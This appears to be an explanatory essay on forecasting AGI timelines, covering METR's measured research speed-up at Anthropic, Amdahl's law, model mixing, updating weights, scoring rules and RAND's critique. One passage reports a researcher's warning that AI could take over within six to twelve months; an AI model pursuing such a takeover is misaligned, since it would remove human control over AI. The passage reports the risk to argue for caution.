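|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending how fast AI's speed-up of research grows with benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
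| Using only the full model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods rely heavily on data from one company over about a year. The February date is also weak because it comes only from the simulations that had predicted what METR found. These made up at most 4% of the simulations in any version of the model, and their settings were extreme. The date becomes later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The team thought its model had gone wrong somewhere but could not confidently identify the cause.

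How far a forecaster should update depends on whether the model or METR's estimate is more trustworthy. Suppose the true speed-up from AI is either 1.7, to which the model assigned a 4% probability, or 1.3. To use invented ratios, if METR's evidence would be ten times as likely under 1.7 as under 1.3, the probability of 1.7 rises from 4% to only 29%. If it would be a hundred times as likely, the probability rises to 81%. The model had already been wrong by years more than once, which is a good reason not to treat its 4% as firm. But METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had been only 1.3 times the earlier one.

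The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would more than qualify as AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher might not, because it could excel at AI research but be unable to do many other jobs.

### Would faster research leave a slow remainder?

If the obstacles to AGI are research problems, AI that speeds up research could clear them sooner, even those nobody has identified yet. Kokotajlo, who had made this argument to Patel, developed it in December 2025. He thought the two most plausible limits of current AI were in learning on the job and learning from little data. But he doubted that AI had to overcome either limit before it could automate most AI research, and he expected automated research to find solutions soon afterwards.

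This works only if research can overcome the obstacles. In the earlier invented example, five obstacles in series each take four years. If AI makes work on four of them ten times faster, those four take 1.6 years instead of 16. If the fifth depends on something AI cannot speed up, it still takes four years, so the total is 5.6 years.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a research project. If 80% of the work runs ten times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. However fast the 80% becomes, the project can't run more than five times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

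Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a different formula, which has no such ceiling. She now works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her calculation works backwards from METR's result:

- Capabilities grow through better software and through more training computation. If software accounts for between half and two-thirds of the growth, it must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
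- Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, software progress grows with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after months of rapid progress the figure must be higher, perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, which would help far more than hiring ten times as many people. She writes that if each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

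The two formulas give similar answers at today's speed-up and very different ones later:

| Researchers' work is faster by | Software progress, Cotra's formula | Whole project, if 20% of the work never speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 4.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 5 times |

We therefore cannot tell which formula is right from the speed-up that METR measured. Cotra's seems more realistic if researchers can switch to projects that need fewer slow experiments, and Lifland expected some of this switching. A fixed remainder is more realistic if every important advance needs a long training run or information that can only come from the outside world.

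Research taste could also be part of the remainder. The August update mentions early results in which the model Opus 5 showed about the same taste as human experts, but on problems with checkable answers. The AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless suggest that AI's taste may be worse on other problems. Ideas could also get harder to find faster than AI's taste improves. In the December model's median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the model's simulations, the doublings got faster.

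*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottlenecks to the acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, and a one-year outlook cannot rule out later obstacles. Brendan Halstead, one of the team's forecasters, allowed for "unknown serial bottlenecks" by requiring, in a quarter of his simulations, at least six months between an Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. This allowance is modest, since LeCun's mountains could take much longer to cross.

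### How others responded

The strongest warning came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano told Patel that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until developers had much better ways to align and secure it. He considered this a serious risk but was not giving it as his median date. Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030.

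Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought some people had overreacted. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He pointed out that small differences in the rate of acceleration change the date a lot. He thought the companies' statements had already justified most of the change in forecasts, so people who moved theirs sharply in November were correcting earlier mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

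Sayash Kapoor, whose work with colleagues stresses the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, was not surprised that METR found AI weaker at judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected more broadly, using data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The models' 80% time horizons predicted from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as their horizons on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google.

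A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by 18 months at the current rate, which would matter a great deal for a forecast of 2027 but little for one of 2035. But Naam found that the gap was widening. OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the lag will grow too.

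Naam's data suggest that rising benchmark scores may translate slowly into longer stretches of real research, which a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do without human help. The data don't contradict METR's main result at Anthropic, because that result measures the growth of benchmark scores rather than time horizons.

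## How to combine the evidence into a forecast, as of December 2026

Base rates, serial obstacles and measured trends lead to very different dates for AGI. A forecaster who isn't sure which to trust can combine them:

1. Define the event, and decide who will judge whether it has happened.
2. Write down several models, any of which could be right.
3. Give each model a weight, meaning the probability that it is the best guide.
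4. Combine the models into probabilities for a range of dates.
5. Say in advance which observations would change the forecast.
6. Score the models on milestones that are due sooner.

### Defining the event

Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart, so it makes no sense to average forecasts of different ones.

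Even a single definition can have a vague boundary. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it from below and plan for it, but they can't say exactly when they entered it. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best AI at the time already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but considers the question debatable.

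A forecast therefore needs a judge as well as a definition. In the example below, AGI has arrived when more than half of a named panel of experts agrees that AI does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. The forecast should also state its conditions, such as whether it assumes nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### Mixing three models

The example uses three models with invented numbers. The base-rate model gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving each year. The serial-obstacle model has an unknown number of obstacles and an average wait of 20 years. The trend model extrapolates recent progress. The forecaster gives the base-rate model a weight of 0.2, the serial-obstacle model 0.3 and the trend model 0.5.

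| AGI by the end of | Base rate (0.2) | Serial obstacles (0.3) | Trend (0.5) | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2% | 10% | 50% | 28% |
| 2030 | 4% | 18% | 70% | 41% |
| 2035 | 9% | 36% | 85% | 55% |
| 2040 | 13% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| 2050 | 21% | 70% | 95% | 73% |

Each figure in the last column is a weighted average. For 2030 it is

0.2 × 4% + 0.3 × 18% + 0.5 × 70% = about 41%.

The mix gives a 50% chance of AGI by around 2033, although none of the three models has a median near that year. It also gives a 27% chance that AGI comes after 2050 or never.

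The forecaster should average the models' probabilities, not their dates. The models' median dates are about 2095, 2040 and 2028, and the weighted average of those dates is 2045. That is twelve years later than the median of the combined distribution, mainly because the base-rate model's median is so late.

Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, combines forecasts by dropping extreme answers and taking the geometric mean of the odds, according to Sarma and colleagues. With the weights above and no answers dropped, the geometric mean gives AGI a 34% chance by 2030 instead of 41%. A weighted average makes more sense if one of the models is probably about right but the forecaster doesn't know which.

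Models that rely on the same evidence should share a weight. Weighting the three models equally gives a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. If the forecaster adds four more trend models, all much like the one in the table, and weights all seven equally, the chance rises to 53%, even though the additions contain almost no new information. The same problem affects the dates that Lifland and colleagues calculated in November, since most of their methods used data from Anthropic.

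It is also wise to reserve some weight for a model nobody has thought of, since METR's November estimates exceeded what even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model predicted. With a tenth of the weight reserved, the chance of AGI by 2030 could be anywhere from 37% to 47%, depending on the probability the missing model would assign.

### Stating the whole distribution

A median alone can hide most of what a forecaster believes. In August, Lifland and colleagues published these dates for the Automated Coder:

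| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are only about two years apart, but the dates in the last column differ by forty years. Lifland saw a real chance that the Automated Coder was decades away, while Kokotajlo saw little chance of that. A government that asked only for medians would wrongly conclude that the three almost agreed.

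Forethought gives a similar example. In March, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he saw a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "four years" as "between three and five years", and that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

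### What to do when a date passes

Suppose 2028 ends without AGI. To update the weights, the forecaster multiplies each one by the probability of this outcome under its model, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the new weights add up to 1.

| Model | Old weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by the end of 2028 | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.2 | 98% | 0.196 | 0.27 |
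| Serial obstacles | 0.3 | 90% | 0.270 | 0.38 |
| Trend | 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.716 | 1.00 |

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, the trend model will no longer have the most weight, but it will keep about a third. The miss would be only moderate evidence against the model, which gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. A model that gave it a 95% chance would drop from a weight of 0.5 to 0.05. If AGI does arrive by then, the trend model's weight will rise to 0.88.

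Given that AGI did not arrive by the end of 2028, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is now 2%, 9% and 40% under the three models. Combining them with the new weights gives 18%, down from 41%. Most of this fall is due to half the time having passed, since the old weights would have given 23%.

A missed date is a reason to trust some models less, but it doesn't show that forecasting has failed. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, someone who remembers only the trend model's median would count that as another failed prediction, even though the mix of models gave that outcome a 72% chance.

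In practice the forecaster would by then know much more than whether AGI had arrived. If time horizons had stopped growing in 2027, the trend model should lose far more weight than it does here. If they had grown as predicted and AGI still hadn't arrived, the mistake would more likely be in the assumption about how long a horizon AGI requires.

### Scoring forecasts

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number that can be used to compare forecasters. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

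In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports. AI won gold, so their Brier scores on this question were

(1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 for the experts and (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters.

Both scores are very bad, but if AI had failed, both would have been below 0.01. We can therefore learn little about a forecaster's skill from a single question, and the scores are useful only when averaged over many.

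Forecasters can expect their best Brier score when they report the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

Updating the weights of models distinguishes between small probabilities more sharply than the Brier score does. The experts had given AI's success 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, so the update would multiply the weight of a model with the experts' forecast by 3.7 relative to one with the superforecasters' forecast. Their Brier scores differ by only about an eighth. This matters for AGI because a model that gives early arrival a very low probability can get almost the same Brier score as one that gives it a probability of practically zero.

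### Why short questions are an imperfect test

A forecast of AGI by a given year can be scored once that year is over, but until AGI arrives, every such score favors whoever gave the lowest probability. Someone who had given AGI no chance in every year since 1956 would have a perfect record so far, but would be completely wrong if they gave the same forecast for the year AGI arrives.

Forecasters therefore have to rely on other questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and more research on how to turn the results into weights for longer-range forecasts. They note that a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 identified people and methods that did much better than simple baselines. They also cite Jacob Steinhardt's 2021–2023 experiment on forecasting AI test scores. By its second year, machine-learning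 researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still expected too little progress.

Forecasters should choose the scoring method in advance, because it can change the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo first put progress at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% or 84%, depending on whether they used the mean or the median.

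Skill at forecasting the near future may not carry over to forecasting AGI. A question about next year's test scores has a clear answer and a recent trend to extend. A forecast of AGI also depends on which abilities the tests leave out and whether some unseen obstacle remains. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions did not predict their views on long-term risks, though those views were about catastrophes, not the date of AGI.

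Discussion may not settle the weights either, so two careful people may still weight the same three models very differently. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much.

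### RAND's criticism of existing methods

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is the broadest recent assessment of AGI forecasting. Language models wrote most of its text, and human researchers directed and checked the work.

Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasting is immature. Competing research groups have refined climate models for decades, but influential AGI forecasting models usually come from one person or a small team, and nobody systematically tries to reproduce their results. AI researchers know the technology but may not be good forecasters, while superforecasters have the opposite problem. No evidence yet shows which kind of expertise deserves more weight.

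Benchmark scores are less reliable when a model or its developer may have seen the questions beforehand. On a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced results for its o3 model.

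Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but companies then planned their research to meet it. A forecast of AGI by 2030 might likewise attract investment that brings AGI closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

Sarma and colleagues have little confidence in any particular date, but more in trends in computing power and investment and in the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates. They are probably too confident in that shift, because they treat surveys, prediction markets and models as independent, although all three reflect the same visible progress. Investment isn't fully independent evidence either, as they acknowledge, because the highest-spending companies often make the boldest predictions.

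### Are exact probabilities misleading?

Sarma and colleagues decline to give a definitive date for AGI because "such precision would be misleading". The same objection applies to the 41% in the example above. It looks like a measurement, and readers may remember it but forget that the weights behind it are guesses. If the trend model's weight were 0.3, with the rest divided between the other two in the same proportion, the answer would be 30%. If it were 0.7, the answer would be 53%.

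A deeper version of the objection is that AGI may not be a single threshold. AI can be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields might be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. Sarma and colleagues also consider that researchers may not yet agree on what would count as evidence, in which case more data may not resolve their disagreement.

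Ord's essay offers a good reply to the worry about precision. He agrees that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, but concludes that forecasters should spread their probabilities widely rather than stop giving them. Ord told Wiblin that his median was 2038 but he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. That range is wide, but it is still a reason to reject some plans, such as one that works only if AI takes at least twenty years.

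Anyone who has to act must still guess whether early arrival is likely, even if forecasters refuse to give a number. A number at least lets other people see the assumption and change it. The sensible compromise is to round the result, for example from 41% to "about 40%", and to show how much it changes with different weights. The deeper objection, that the threshold for AGI is vague, is harder to answer. Separate forecasts for several abilities and a named panel of judges would both help, but neither would make the threshold precise.

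### Scenarios, triggers and conditional questions

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts mainly to decide which futures to plan for. They suggest treating early AGI like a crisis over Taiwan, which governments prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. Probabilities still matter for deciding how much to spend on each scenario, since no government can prepare fully for all of them.

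They also recommend choosing triggers, meaning observations that would prompt planners to reconsider. Their examples include AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own and AI systems that automate more than half of AI research. The first is nearer, and its date can be roughly estimated from the 50% time horizon, which was 27 hours in November 2026. The horizon would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about May 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in about October if it doubles every seven. Completing half the tasks of that length would not show that AI could be trusted with such projects, so a stricter trigger would be met later.

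A trigger should start a review rather than an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues point out that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people argue about what they mean once AI has crossed them.

Their third recommendation is to ask conditional questions. A 41% chance of AGI by 2030 doesn't tell a government what difference its own decisions would make. Suppose that the figure assumes no deliberate slowdown, and that an international agreement to slow development would reduce it to 15%. The government then knows that an agreement would lower the chance by 26 points. If it thinks such an agreement is 25% likely, its overall forecast should be

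0.75 × 41% + 0.25 × 15% = about 35%.

### Costs belong in the decision

Preparing too late could let companies release dangerous systems before anyone has built safeguards. Preparing too early also has harms, which are easier to overlook. Money spent preparing for AGI can't go to present problems, and hasty regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals or discourage useful research. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the possibility of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending.

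These costs should affect what people do, but not how likely they think AGI is. Suppose, in invented units, that if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, being unprepared would cause a loss of 100, and that a measure costing 30 would prevent all of it. At a probability of 41%, the measure prevents an expected loss of 41, so it is worth taking. At 18%, it prevents an expected loss of only 18, so it isn't. A measure that costs 5 and prevents the same loss is worth taking at either probability. If the measure costing 30 prevents only half the loss, it saves about 20 on average at a probability of 41%, which is too little to justify it.

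Two people can therefore agree on 41% and still choose differently because they disagree about the losses or about how well a measure would work. Someone who raises the probability because the losses would be terrible, say to 80%, or lowers it because preparation is expensive, counts the same consideration twice, once in the forecast and again in the decision.

Sarma and colleagues favor measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as training people in government to evaluate AI systems. They think security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, even before companies release them. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments need to set up the programs beforehand because that takes years.

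Ord compares a minister who picks whichever plausible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He wants governments to put extra effort into preparing for transformative AI to arrive early, because that is when the world will be least ready. But he also defends slow projects, such as writing books. He thinks a book takes about five years to have much effect, and in March he put the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about one in five, so a new book had roughly a four in five chance of being in time.

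Since METR's November report, a five-year project looks riskier than it did in March. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes superintelligence will arrive then and has no fallback.
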